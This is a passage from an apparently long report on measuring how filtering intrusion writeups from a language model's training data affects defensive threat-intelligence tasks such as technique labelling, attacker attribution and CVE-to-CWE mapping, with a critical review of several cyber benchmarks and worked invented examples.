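The Harrow writeup contains the sentence "The installer used schtasks for persistence." A test question could be "If Harrow only restarts the server, will Tinroof run again?" The answer is yes, but to work it out a reader has to know that schtasks is the Windows command for scheduling programs and that persistence means surviving a restart. An evaluator could put those two definitions in the prompt without mentioning Harrow or Tinroof. The reader would then only have to connect them with the sentence.

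A single question proves nothing, so the evaluator would write several hundred and give them to both models in both forms. The results might look like this, in invented numbers:

| | Without glossary | With glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 80% | 82% |
| Filtered model | 66% | 78% |
| Raw loss | 14 points | 4 points |

The glossary recovered 10 of the 14 points lost, so most of the loss was in vocabulary, which a company could supply in every prompt at little expense. The other four points could reflect either weaker reading or missing background that doesn't fit in a glossary, such as the knowledge that attackers often leave themselves a second way in.

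As a control, the evaluator could ask both models similar questions about railway accident reports, which a cyber filter should leave untouched. If the filtered model does as well as the unfiltered one on those, its general reading comprehension is probably intact. The evaluator should also try a glossary of irrelevant terms, of the same length as the real one, because GPT-4o's results in AttackSeqBench suggest that extra text in the prompt can lower a score by itself.

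### Extracting names from a report

Some open-book tasks should need hardly any background knowledge, such as entity extraction, in which a model lists the attackers, vulnerabilities and techniques that a report describes. A simple search program could find all the CVE identifiers because they have a fixed format, but deciding which ones belong to the attack is difficult.

Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, tested in October 2026 how well models extract entities from full-length reports about 354 attack campaigns. Two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, found 81% to 98% of the entities in the answer key for the test reports, but only 6% to 34% of the entities they listed were in the key. A flagship model, GPT-6.1-Sol, did no better on vulnerabilities. It found 90% of those in the key, but only about 6% of the vulnerabilities it listed were in the key.

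The models rarely invented anything. Qian sampled 360 of the inexpensive models' answers and weighted the sample to represent all of them. About 66% named something that the report mentioned only as background, and another 20% were relevant to the attack but missing from the key. About 10% were correct, and 1% had no support in the text. Qian presents these as shares of the errors, although they include the correct answers. The figures are approximate because other language models labelled the answers, and no person has yet checked the labels. The key is also strict, since it lists at most two vulnerabilities per test report, while GLM-5.3-Flash named 15 on average.

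In Harrow's case, the writeup might compare the Quayline flaw with an older one in a rival product, and a model making this mistake would list both. Filtering would probably have little effect on the model's ability to find identifiers, but it might make the confusion worse if familiarity with writeups helps a model recognise background passages. Qian's study can't show that.

One of Qian's other experiments would be useful for measuring the effects of filtering. Qian added a sentence to 45 reports that mentioned a fake vulnerability and said it was unrelated to the attack. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still linked the vulnerability to the attack in 27% of cases, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 4.5%. No model can have memorized a fake vulnerability, so if the filtered model made this mistake more often than the unfiltered one, the difference could not come from remembering the answer.

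Qian reused the reports from an earlier audit by Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, *Large language models are unreliable for cyber threat intelligence* (2025). According to Qian, the audit found that extraction systems claiming 83% to 97% precision had been tested on passages of 18 to 106 words. On full-length reports, the models it tested missed more than a fifth of the entities and were overconfident. A comparison that used only short excerpts could therefore miss a loss that appears in real reports. The audit also measured 67% to 72% precision for vulnerabilities, about ten times Qian's figure, and Qian attributes the gap to a different scoring rule. Two models' scores are therefore hard to compare unless both are scored by the same rule.

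### An analyst's whole job

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *CyberThreat-Eval* that security analysts almost never receive multiple-choice questions. The team built its tests from the daily work of threat intelligence staff at Microsoft, who first decide which incoming articles deserve attention, then search for more information, and finally draft a report. The tests covered GPT-4o, o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini further trained on Microsoft's security data. These models are well behind current ones, so the differences in scores between tasks are more informative than the scores themselves.

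In the first step, the models sorted 488 articles. They accepted at least 91% of the articles the analysts wanted, but only 27% to 40% of the articles they accepted were wanted. A model could accept every wanted article by accepting everything, so any loss from filtering would have to show up in the share of accepted articles that were wanted. In the search step, GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 pages with useful new information per incident, while its further-trained version found 0.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that the trained version searched less because it already knew more. If they are right, a filtered model might search more and score higher, which could mislead an evaluator.

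As part of the drafting step, the models extracted traces of the attack, such as file fingerprints and network addresses. Between 69% and 88% of what they extracted was correct. The models also wrote two short accounts for each of 412 articles, one explaining how the attack happened and one describing the attackers. A language model scored these accounts from 1 to 5, after the team had adjusted the scoring model's instructions until it agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time.

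GPT-4o scored 3.7 for relevance when it explained the attack, but only 1.5 when it described the attackers. On the same tasks, o3-mini scored 4.7 and 4.0. The further-trained GPT-4o apparently also scored 4.0 on the attackers, but its published scores match o3-mini's to within 0.001 on all six criteria. That looks like a copying error, so the benefit of the extra training is uncertain.

The gap between the two accounts is plausible, because an article usually explains the attack in detail but may say little about the attackers' past. In one example, a model correctly described a group called WIRTE as linked to Hamas, but didn't mention that it had been active since at least 2018, whom it usually targeted or what tools it used, all of which the experts expected. Like Copper Heron's past, that history is mostly in older writeups, so describing the attackers partly requires recall even with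 the article in the prompt. A filter that removed writeups should therefore harm a model's descriptions of attackers more than its explanations of attacks.

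## Testing the extraction of attack techniques

Suppose the Harrow writeup says, "The installer registered a task named UpdateCheck that ran every morning at six." An analyst would label this T1053, MITRE's number for scheduled tasks. Harrow's staff can use the number to find MITRE's detection advice, and another company can use it to check whether its own tools cover the same behaviour. CTIBench and AthenaBench both test whether a model can identify these numbers, but only CTIBench gives the model a list to choose from. The list makes a large difference when part of the model's training data has been filtered out.

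### From a sentence to a number

*TRACE-CTI* (2026), a proposal for auditing technique labels, describes the analyst's task as finding the passages about attackers' behaviour and attaching the right identifiers. It helps to divide the second half again, because a reader can understand what the attackers did without knowing MITRE's number for it. The model then has three steps to complete:

- It finds the behaviour in the text. The evidence may be spread over several sentences, with background in between.
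- It recognises the behaviour as a known technique, in this case a scheduled task that keeps malware running.
- It recalls the identifier, T1053.

Filtering would probably harm a model's ability to find the behaviour least, because the whole text is in the prompt. How much it harmed recognition would depend on the technique. Scheduled tasks also appear in administrators' manuals, but process hollowing, in which an attacker starts a harmless program and replaces its code in memory, appears almost only in writing about attacks. A model trained without that writing might classify process hollowing as an ordinary program starting and report nothing.

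ATT&CK's identifiers are arbitrary, so a model can learn that T1053 stands for "Scheduled Task/Job" only from ATT&CK or from text that cites it. A broad topic filter would remove nearly all of both, while a filter for attack detail would mainly remove the writeups that show what techniques look like in practice. *CTI2TTP* (2026), which describes an extraction system, attributes some labelling errors to differences between the wording of reports and ATT&CK's official terms. A model that had learned only the official terms might connect "Scheduled Task/Job" with T1053 but have trouble labelling "schtasks".

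### CTI-ATE and the Janicab example

Alam and colleagues took the 60 descriptions in CTI-ATE from ATT&CK's information on malware. Half concern malware reported in 2024, and the rest older malware. The official answers leave out sub-techniques, so a model that cannot tell a Windows task from its Mac equivalent can still get full marks. Alam and colleagues report 397 "unique" techniques, but ATT&CK's enterprise catalogue had only about 200 in 2024, not counting sub-techniques. The figure is probably the total number of correct answers, which would average six or seven per description.

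The prompt lists all the enterprise technique identifiers, but the published template doesn't show whether it also includes their names. The prompts average about 1,700 tokens, which leaves room for short names. If the names are there, the model only has to match a behaviour to an entry. A list of bare identifiers would stop the model from inventing them, but it would still have to know what each one meant.

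One example concerns Janicab, Mac malware that recorded sound and took screenshots, then sent both to the attackers' server. It kept itself running with a cron job, the Mac version of a scheduled task, and used a valid Apple developer's ID to get past security checks. The official answer has four identifiers: T1123 (Audio Capture), T1053 (Scheduled Task), T1113 (Screen Capture) and T1553 (Subvert Trust Controls).

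Suppose a model gets the first three right but gives T1036 (Masquerading) in place of T1553. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the official answers that it found. Both are three out of four, or 0.75. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here F1 is also 0.75. Other mistakes cost less:

| Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
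|---|---|---|---|
| Three right, one wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three right, nothing else | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| All four right, plus T1041 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

T1041 is the theft of data over the attackers' own control channel. According to the description, Janicab sent its recordings to a control server, so an analyst could defend the extra answer, but it counts as wrong. The second row matters more for filtering because a filtered model that gives no answer when its confidence is low will outscore one that guesses wrongly, even if both have the same knowledge. Evaluators should therefore publish precision and recall as well as F1.

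### Two ways to average

The CTIBench paper describes the CTI-ATE metric as micro-F1 in its text but labels it macro-F1 in the heading of its results table. Micro-F1 pools all the answers into one score, so common techniques dominate. Macro-F1 usually averages separate scores for each technique, so a technique that appears once counts as much as one that appears forty times.

Suppose a test contains only two techniques. Command execution appears in 40 descriptions, and the model always identifies it. Audio capture appears in two, and the model misses both. Micro-F1 is 0.98, while macro-F1 is 0.50. A filter is likely to reduce accuracy most on rare techniques, because few mentions of them will survive elsewhere in the training data. Micro-F1 could hide most of that loss, so a developer should report both scores.

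Micro-F1 also gives a lot of credit for guessing what malware usually does. A program that gave the same six popular techniques for every description and got two right on average would score about 0.32, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.31. As with weakness mapping, an evaluator should use the score of such a program as the floor.

### The 2024 scores and the knowledge cutoff

Alam and colleagues also compared each model's scores on malware from before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

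| Model | All descriptions | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

These models are now outdated. GPT-3.5's overall score is lower than both of its partial scores, which is impossible if all three are micro-F1 scores from the same answers. At least one of the scores must use a different formula, come from a different run, or contain an error.

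Four of the five models did slightly worse on newer malware, and Gemini did noticeably better. Alam and colleagues consider the differences mostly insignificant, which seems right given how few descriptions there were.

The training cutoff only partly imitates data filtering. A model can't have read about malware that appeared after its training data ended, but it has read about a great deal of older malware that used the same techniques. The small gaps between results before and after the cutoff suggest that remembering a particular piece of malware helps little on this task, but they are almost no evidence of how a model would perform if it had never read an intrusion writeup.

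### AthenaBench's 500 scenarios

In *AthenaBench*, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) made the task larger and removed the list. They selected ATT&CK techniques created or modified between January 2024 and July 2025, and had GPT-5 rewrite the descriptions as short attack scenarios to keep models from recognising MITRE's phrases. In one of the 500 scenarios, an attacker turns off a Windows server's protection software, adds a folder to its exceptions and suppresses event logging. The only correct answer is T1562 (Impair Defenses).

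The date range protects against memorization less than it seems to, because it includes old entries that MITRE edited recently, and their numbers may already have been in the models' training data. This is partly an advantage for measuring a filter, because the benchmark can show a loss from filtering only if the unfiltered model learned the material.

The table compares accuracy on these scenarios with accuracy on AthenaBench's multiple-choice knowledge test, which has five options per question. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the top scores do not show the best current performance.

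| Model | Knowledge test | Technique extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 | 78.7% | 35.8% |
| Llama-Primus-Merged | 76.3% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.9% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.7% | 5.6% |

GPT-4 and Qwen3-14B score almost the same on the knowledge test, but GPT-4 does almost twice as well on technique extraction. The smaller Qwen models can evidently answer many questions about threats when given options, but they find it much harder to produce the right technique number unaided. This is consistent with their having understood many of the scenarios without firmly learning the numbers, though they may also have understood the scenarios less well.

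Llama-Primus-Merged, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra security training, gained 4.5 points on the knowledge test and doubled its extraction score. The extraction task therefore looks sensitive to how much security text a model has learned from, so it is promising for detecting a filter's effect. But the gain doesn't predict how much the score would fall if text were removed, because the extra training added text and may also have taught the model to answer in the required form. Ovadia and colleagues used the same task in 2026 to evaluate their security-trained MiST models.

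A small research model would be a poor choice for this test when no list is provided. Qwen3-4B already scores under 6%, so no filter could lower its score by more than 6 points.

In a related AthenaBench task, the model reads a similar scenario and has to name the official ATT&CK mitigations, which also have arbitrary identifiers. GPT-5 had the best F1, at only 33%. Mitigations are closer to what a defender needs than the name of the attack, but the published prompt requires exactly four, even though the correct number varies. If a technique has only one official mitigation, a model that follows the prompt can't get an F1 above 40%. Someone using this task to measure a filter should remove that requirement from the prompt.

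### Separating understanding from recall

A filtered model might read about UpdateCheck and answer, "The attackers created a scheduled task so that the malware would start again every day. This is T1547." The explanation is right, but the number is wrong. AthenaBench marks the whole answer wrong, just as it would if the model had misunderstood what the task was. An analyst could look up the right number in a few seconds, but might miss the attack if the explanation were wrong.

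The difference between GPT-4's scores, 0.64 with a list in CTI-ATE and 36% without one in AthenaBench, is not a reliable measure of the size of this problem, because the two tests also differ in their texts, their scoring and the number of techniques per answer. A proper diagnostic would give the same model the same scenarios with and without the list. Ma and colleagues ran a related experiment, varying how much of an attack the model could read about, but they did not test a list of techniques.

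For a filter, the evaluator would run both models under three conditions. The numbers here are invented:

| What the prompt contains | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Raw loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| Scenario and a list of names and numbers | 72% | 58% | 14 points |
| The same list with one-sentence definitions | 75% | 68% | 7 points |

The list reduces the loss by 21 points, which suggests that the filtered model mostly lacked identifiers. Adding definitions recovers another 7 points, probably because some official names, such as Subvert Trust Controls, mean little to a reader who hasn't seen them. The last 7 points are the most worrying because the model still fails to match the scenario to the right definition.

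A list also lets a model eliminate wrong answers, so some of the 21 points may not be due to forgotten numbers. The evaluator could check by asking "Which technique is T1053?" without any scenario. The evaluator could also have the model describe the technique in its own words, and ask a person who doesn't know which model wrote the answer to judge it. A few hundred answers would be enough for a useful comparison, though marking them would take days.

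The list should cover the whole catalogue, because a short list of the right answer and nine others would make the task far easier than an analyst's real job. The list should also appear in the same order for both models, because small models may handle a long prompt badly for reasons unrelated to security.

For some models, forgotten identifiers may hardly matter. GPT-5 gained only 3.6 points on technique extraction when it could search the web, compared with 19 points on mitigations. If its extraction errors had come mainly from forgotten identifiers, searching should have fixed more of them. A filtered model might gain much more from search, but that would need to be tested separately.

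### Disagreement about the right label

Some extraction systems have reported nearly perfect scores. *TTPXHunter* (Rani, Saha and colleagues, 2024) reported an F1 of 97% on 149 real reports that the researchers had assembled themselves. A broader comparison the following year was much less encouraging. *SoK* (Büchel, Paladini and colleagues, 2025), short for "systematization of knowledge", reviewed over 40 papers on the subject, whose results were largely impossible to compare because they used different datasets and rules. The team rebuilt the 16 basic methods from these papers and tested them on the same two public datasets.

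When the possible techniques were known in advance, language models and trained classifiers did best. When any technique in ATT&CK could appear, an older approach based on rules and word searches did better than both. Büchel and colleagues concluded that automatic extraction was not yet reliable enough to use without supervision. The models they compared are no longer current, so the older approach may no longer do best. It is still a useful baseline, because filtering a language model's training data doesn't affect a word search. If the word search does as well as the unfiltered model, a defender could use it to make up for whatever the filtered model loses.

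Part of the difficulty is that the labels overlap. Büchel and colleagues give the example of T1547.001, using registry keys to start a program at login, and T1112, changing the Windows registry. Malware that adds itself to the startup keys does both. The techniques differ in the attacker's purpose, which even an expert may not be able to tell from a single sentence. At Harrow, one analyst might label UpdateCheck only as a scheduled task, while another might also label it as masquerading because the name sounds innocent.

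Researchers can measure how often this happens by having several people label the same text. *CTI-HAL* (2025), a dataset labelled by hand from threat reports, uses Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when people agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The CTI-HAL team judged its labels reliable on this measure. CTI-ATE takes its answers from MITRE, and the CTIBench paper reports no comparable check of whether other experts would give the same answers.

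Ambiguous labels can make filtering seem to harm a model's understanding of attacks more than it does. When two labels are defensible, the unfiltered model may have read enough of ATT&CK to learn which one MITRE prefers. A filtered model that picks the other label has not learned that convention, but it may understand the attack just as well. One remedy is to have two or more experts label a sample independently, accept any answer that at least one of them gave, and measure how much of the filtered model's drop in score remains.

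### Starting from raw logs

Analysts often have to identify techniques before anyone has written a report. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 people who produce threat intelligence at five organisations, and 10 of them said that mapping observed behaviour to standard categories was a challenge. Only three used language models in this work.

The team then tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 on evidence it had produced itself. It ran 49 malware samples in a sandbox, a sealed computer that records what a program does, and replayed five real attack campaigns in a controlled network. In one test, the models had to map the malicious behaviour to ATT&CK techniques. Initial labels came from the sandbox's automatic annotations for the malware, and from the published reports and the team's own records for the campaigns. Two analysts then worked out the final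 labels independently and settled their differences by discussion.

The models recovered techniques that the sandbox's fixed rules had missed. But they had trouble tying each technique to the evidence, and Vasan and colleagues concluded that an analyst still has to check the results.

A test like this would complement CTI-ATE well. For Tinroof, the model would get a line recording that a program had run schtasks with certain settings, among thousands of lines about normal Windows activity. Finding the behaviour would be much harder because no writer has already picked out the event or described it as suspicious. New logs from a private sandbox also can't be in the training data, although published reports of the replayed campaigns might be.

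Filtering could raise or lower a model's score. A filtered model might overlook a malicious command in a log because it has never read how attackers use it. An unfiltered model might expect a scheduled task because it has read many attack writeups, and report one that the log doesn't contain. To tell these errors apart, the evaluator should require the model to quote the log line behind each technique, and count an answer as fully correct only if the line supports it.

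## Testing attribution to threat actors

A year after the break-in at Harrow, somebody steals files from a port operator in much the same way. The malware has a new name and sends the data to a new address, and the port's security firm wants to know whether Copper Heron is responsible again. The firm can't tell from the scheduled task alone, because so many attackers use one, but a combination of smaller habits might identify the group. Copper Heron mostly steals from shipping companies, names its tasks after software updates, sends data out before office hours and rents servers from the same two hosting companies. An analyst knows this from reading half a dozen writeups that each mentioned one or two of these habits.

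Attribution should therefore suffer more than any other CTIBench task from a filter that removes intrusion writeups. The prompt contains the new report, but the model has to compare it with past attacks from memory. Short catalogues also describe attackers. One is MISP Galaxy, a public set of entries on groups, malware and tools, which Ovadia and colleagues included in their training sources. Its entries average about 300 tokens, compared with about 2,500 for the security reports in the same collection. An entry that short has room for a group's names and usual victims, but hardly for the servers and scraps of code that connect one attack to another.

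### How CTI-TAA works

Alam and colleagues built CTI-TAA from 50 reports by security companies about advanced persistent threats (APTs), the industry's term for skilled attackers, often working for a state, who stay inside a network for a long time. The team replaced the names of each group and its campaigns with a placeholder, and told the model in the prompt that malware names were missing too. The model has to name the group and briefly explain why. The prompts average about 3,000 tokens, so they usually contain a fair amount of evidence.

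An evaluator should check that the malware names have been removed. If "Tinroof" were still in the Harrow report, a model could answer from a single catalogue line listing Tinroof as malware used by Copper Heron, and a filter that left the catalogues in the training data would seem to do little harm. Without the name, the model has to identify the group by its habits.

Each answer gets one of three grades, which Alam and colleagues illustrate with answers from GPT-4:

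- **Correct** means that the model named the group or one of its aliases. The official answer to one report was CHRYSENE, an Iranian espionage group. GPT-4 answered OilRig, another name for the same group.
- **Plausible** means that the report lacked the detail to identify the group, but the model named a related one. GPT-4 answered APT35 when the group was MuddyWater. Both come from Iran, attack targets in the Middle East and North America, and work in several stages.
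- **Incorrect** covers everything else. GPT-4 took APT41, a Chinese group, for APT29, partly because both had been active since 2012 and both spied for a state.

According to the paper, the team checked every answer by hand. An appendix also describes a program that follows links between aliases from the model's answer until it reaches the official answer or runs out of links. The aliases come from Malpedia, a public reference on malware and the groups behind it. If that search fails, the program repeats it with MITRE's links between related groups added, and a match then counts as plausible. The program cannot check whether the report really lacked detail, so a careless answer about a very detailed report can also be graded plausible.

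| Model | Correct | Correct or plausible | Correct, before cutoff | Correct, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 86% | 58% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52% | 80% | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 62% | 50% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 74% | 35% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 36% | 25% | 29% |

Plausible answers make up nearly half of Gemini's combined score. If filtering turned a model's correct answers into plausible ones, the combined score would not change, even though a firm that tracks particular groups would have lost most of what it wanted. The loss from filtering should therefore be calculated from correct answers alone.

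### Was GPT-4 remembering the reports?

GPT-4 identified 58% of the groups in reports from before its knowledge cutoff and 42% in later ones. Alam and colleagues take the results for four of the five models, all except Llama 3 8B, as a sign that memorization helps to some extent. One would expect GPT-4 to do better on the older reports if it had read them in training, with the groups' names still in them.

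But the percentages imply very small groups of reports. GPT-4's scores correspond to 18 correct answers out of 31 and 8 out of 19. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far the gap would typically vary by chance with other reports of the same kind, is

√[0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 31 + 0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 19] ≈ 0.14

The gap is 16 points, with a standard error of 14. Three more correct answers on the newer reports would have closed it. An approximate 95% interval runs from 12 points in favour of the newer reports to 44 points in favour of the older ones. If the cutoff made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about a quarter of the time.

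The other models add little evidence. Llama 3 70B has exactly the same figures as GPT-4. GPT-3.5's 50% on older reports appears to be two out of four. Gemini's share of correct answers was higher on the newer reports, and only its combined score is consistent with memorization.

As with CTI-ATE, even a reliable gap in scores would be weak evidence about the effect of filtering, because the models were trained on plenty of older writing about attacks. The gap would mainly reflect whether they had memorized the test reports. Developers can rule out memorization by removing those reports from both models' training data, or by testing only on reports published after both training cutoffs.

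### AthenaBench in 2026

AthenaBench has a similar attribution task with 100 items. Ovadia and colleagues included it in their 2026 tests. The table lists each model's scores on this task and on AthenaBench's technique extraction task.

| Model | Attribution | Technique extraction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.8% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.6% | 43.5% |
| MiST-32B | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 26.4% | 37.3% |
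| GPT-5.4-nano | 20.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0% | 9.4% |
| Primus-70B | 2.2% | 52.7% |

These scores aren't comparable with GPT-4's 52% on CTI-TAA because the reports and the grading differ. The table also leaves out the flagship models of 2026, which may do much better. But the task is clearly hard for models small enough for a research team to afford to train twice. Qwen3-8B gets 15 items right, so a filter could lower its score by at most 15 points. The first four models in the table are within about three items of one another.

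Foundation-Sec-8B, which had further training on a large collection of raw security text, does almost as well on attribution as Qwen3-235B, a far larger general model. This fits the idea that attribution depends on training on the right documents, though the two models also differ in many other ways. The main stage of MiST's security training added only 1.8 points on attribution, which fits the idea less well.

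Primus-70B's attribution score is strange, because the model is one of the better ones at extracting techniques and the 8B version scores 21.4% on attribution. A problem with the format of its answers seems more likely than a lack of knowledge. Ovadia and colleagues extracted answers with fixed rules, so anyone who found a 20-point loss after filtering would want to read the answers before attributing the loss to the missing text.

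### CyLens

Liu, Jang and colleagues (2025) report much higher scores in *CYLENS*. They gave Llama models further training on security text, then tuned them on example questions, including thousands about threat actors. The test used threats disclosed in the two months before the evaluation. The 1-billion-parameter model named the right actor in 79.5% of cases and the 8-billion-parameter model in 83.7%, compared with 40.3% for GPT-4o, now an old model.

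The team kept every threat connected with the test reports out of both stages of training, which is a reasonable guard against memorized answers. The same groups could still appear in training and testing, but that is fair because attribution is supposed to rely on a group's past activity.

A more serious worry is that the questions may have contained their own answers. Liu and colleagues don't describe masking names. In their worked example, a report says that traffic went to addresses "known to be associated with APT28", and the question asks which actor is likely responsible. A model could answer that without knowing anything about APT28. When the team switched off the step that extracts names and other key terms from the report, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 70.2%, while switching off web search lowered it only to 80.3%. We would expect this if many reports named the actor,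 although extracting malware names would also help the model. Liu and colleagues also use the term "actor" rather loosely, since one of their examples is Mirai, a network of hijacked devices.

Liu and colleagues also tested the 8B model without the further training on security text, and its accuracy was 21 points lower, at 62.3%. Comparing two versions of one model is closer to a filtering experiment than comparing the 8B model with GPT-4o. But the added text contained few real intrusion writeups, and language models wrote most of it from entries in vulnerability databases and similar sources. Even without that text, the 8B model beat GPT-4o by 22 points, so about half of the original gap must have another explanation, such as training on similar questions.

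CyLens is therefore weak evidence about how much a model would lose through filtering. If the reports name the actor, a filtered model could score well on the attribution test even after losing nearly all its knowledge of attackers.

### Disputed names, wrong answers and lucky guesses

Security companies use different names for attackers and don't always divide them into the same groups. ESET published the CHRYSENE report under a title that calls the group OilRig. GPT-4 also answered OilRig, which a grader without a list of aliases would have marked wrong.

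Missed aliases don't always distort the comparison. Suppose an unfiltered model identifies 50% of the groups and a filtered model 40%, and the grader wrongly rejects a fifth of the right answers from each. The scores become 40% and 32%. The raw loss shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the relative loss is still 20% if guessing earns nothing. Missed aliases cause a bigger problem if the two models use different names. A filtered model trained only on newspaper coverage of Copper Heron might call it "the Invoice Gang", which no security company's list includes. It would then lose points for correct answers, and the measured loss from filtering would be too large.

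Alias lists can also cause wrong answers to be marked correct. Suppose one company uses the name Group 19 for Copper Heron, while another uses it for a different group called Slate Moth. A program that follows aliases from one list to the next would treat all three names as the same group and accept Slate Moth as the answer for Harrow. If the filtered model confuses the two groups more often than the unfiltered one, the scores will understate the loss from filtering.

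The published attribution may also be wrong. Alam and colleagues note that attackers share tools and try to evade identification, and that analysts have limited data and biases of their own. Ovadia and colleagues list disputed attributions among the hazards in their own training material. For example, Slate Moth may have robbed Harrow using a rented server that Copper Heron had once used. An unfiltered model that had read the writeup, or an article repeating it, would answer "Copper Heron" and be marked right. A filtered model might work out the truth from the evidence and be marked wrong, which would exaggerate the loss from filtering. Using only reports whose attribution a second company had confirmed from its own evidence would help, but it would shrink an already small test and favour the easy cases.

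Guessing has the opposite effect, because it could let a filtered model keep a respectable score even if it had lost every detail of how the groups operate. The MuddyWater case suggests that a model can do well by noticing that the attackers seem to be Iranian and naming a famous Iranian group. A model can learn enough to do this from ordinary news coverage, which most filters would leave in.

An evaluator can measure how well the filtered and unfiltered models identify groups without the full reports by giving them only the victims' country and industry, the date, and the attackers' apparent home country. Suppose both models then name 30% of the groups correctly, and with the full reports the unfiltered model scores 50% and the filtered one 38%. The filtered model's score is 12 points lower, a relative loss of 12 ÷ 50, or 24%. But its gain over the 30% baseline is 8 points instead of 20,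 a relative loss of 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. The second figure is closer to what a threat analyst would notice, because the analyst can usually guess the country without help.

Another option is to have the model choose among four groups from the same country with similar targets. Knowing the country would then not help, so the model would need to know something about the groups' tools, servers or working habits. Random guessing would score 25%, so a small model's score would have less room to drop, but even a small model might score far enough above that for filtering to cause a measurable drop.

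## Testing the mapping of vulnerabilities to weaknesses

An analyst can choose the right weakness type, CWE-434, from the one-sentence description in Quayline's CVE record without having heard of Harrow or Copper Heron. Filtering out only intrusion writeups should therefore reduce performance on this task much less than on attribution, but also removing vulnerability records and the CWE catalogue could reduce it a lot, because the official labels come from them.

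Defenders have had more use for this skill since April 2026. Until then, NIST added a weakness type and a severity score to nearly every new CVE record. As Dixit, Dong and Li explain in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), it now does so only for high-priority flaws, such as those in a US government catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. If Quayline were too obscure to qualify, Harrow's staff would have to find the labels elsewhere or ask a model.

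### How CTI-RCM works

For CTI-RCM, Alam and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 vulnerabilities from the NVD's 2024 records. For each one, the model has to pick from the more than 900 weakness types in the catalogue at the time, giving a short justification followed by the identifier. Unlike the CTI-ATE prompt, the prompt contains no list, so the model has to recall the identifier. An answer is correct only if its identifier exactly matches the NVD's.

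One example in the paper is CVE-2018-15506, a flaw in the program BubbleUPnP. According to its description, the part of the program that reads XML, a common data format, is vulnerable to an "XML External Entity Processing (XXE) attack". The rest of the description says a remote attacker could read files, capture and crack a password, or run commands in a Windows network. MITRE's explanation of the right answer does not use any of these results, because the results of an attack rarely identify the mistake in the code. A search of the CWE catalogue for "XXE" leads to CWE-611, whose entry gives XXE as an alternative name.

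A person could do this by searching. A model without search must already have learned that XXE goes with CWE-611, either from the catalogue or from some of the many NVD records that pair the two. A writeup of a break-in through BubbleUPnP would mostly cover the part that MITRE ignores.

Some descriptions are less helpful. Dixit and colleagues give the example of CVE-2024-0149, a flaw in an NVIDIA driver. Its description mentions unauthorized access to files and limited information disclosure. The NVD labels it CWE-125, which means the program reads memory outside the permitted area, but nothing in the description points to memory. NIST's analysts can consult the vendor's advisory, but the model is given only the description, so it could get this item right only by luck or by remembering the record.

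### Old and new vulnerabilities

Alam and colleagues also tested the models on an older set of vulnerabilities, which they date to 2021. The models could have been trained on those records and their labels, while the 2024 records came after their knowledge cutoffs. Four of the five models did slightly worse on the older set. This is evidence against plain memorization, because the models should have done better on the older set if they had mainly been recalling individual records.

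A slightly lower score on the older set is fairly weak evidence against memorization, because the older set may be harder. In *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, Mosievskiy (2026) trained a small model after removing every vulnerability in both sets from its training data. It scored 75.6% on the newer set and, based on the published figures, about 71.8% on the older one. Memorization can't explain that gap. If the older set is about four points harder, a model could have memorized some of its labels and still scored slightly lower on it. Mosievskiy also reports that the older set covers 2011 to 2021, so some of its labels may follow conventions that analysts have since dropped.

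### A small classifier that matches a security model

Mosievskiy's model is a version of RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters. It assigns a text to a category and cannot write an answer. Mosievskiy trained it on 234,770 CVE descriptions, each paired with one of 205 weakness types. He used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to assign the labels because the NVD's labels are often inconsistent. Training took about four hours on one graphics card.

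RoBERTa scored 75.6% on CTI-RCM, with a 95% interval from 72.8% to 78.2%. Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, a security model 64 times as large, scored 75.3%, a difference of three questions. The comparison isn't quite even, since RoBERTa only has to choose among 205 weakness types. Under the prompt in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), the larger model has to justify its choice and produce an identifier without a list. The larger model can also do many other jobs. But RoBERTa's score shows that a model can do well on this test without being able to explain what an XXE attack is.

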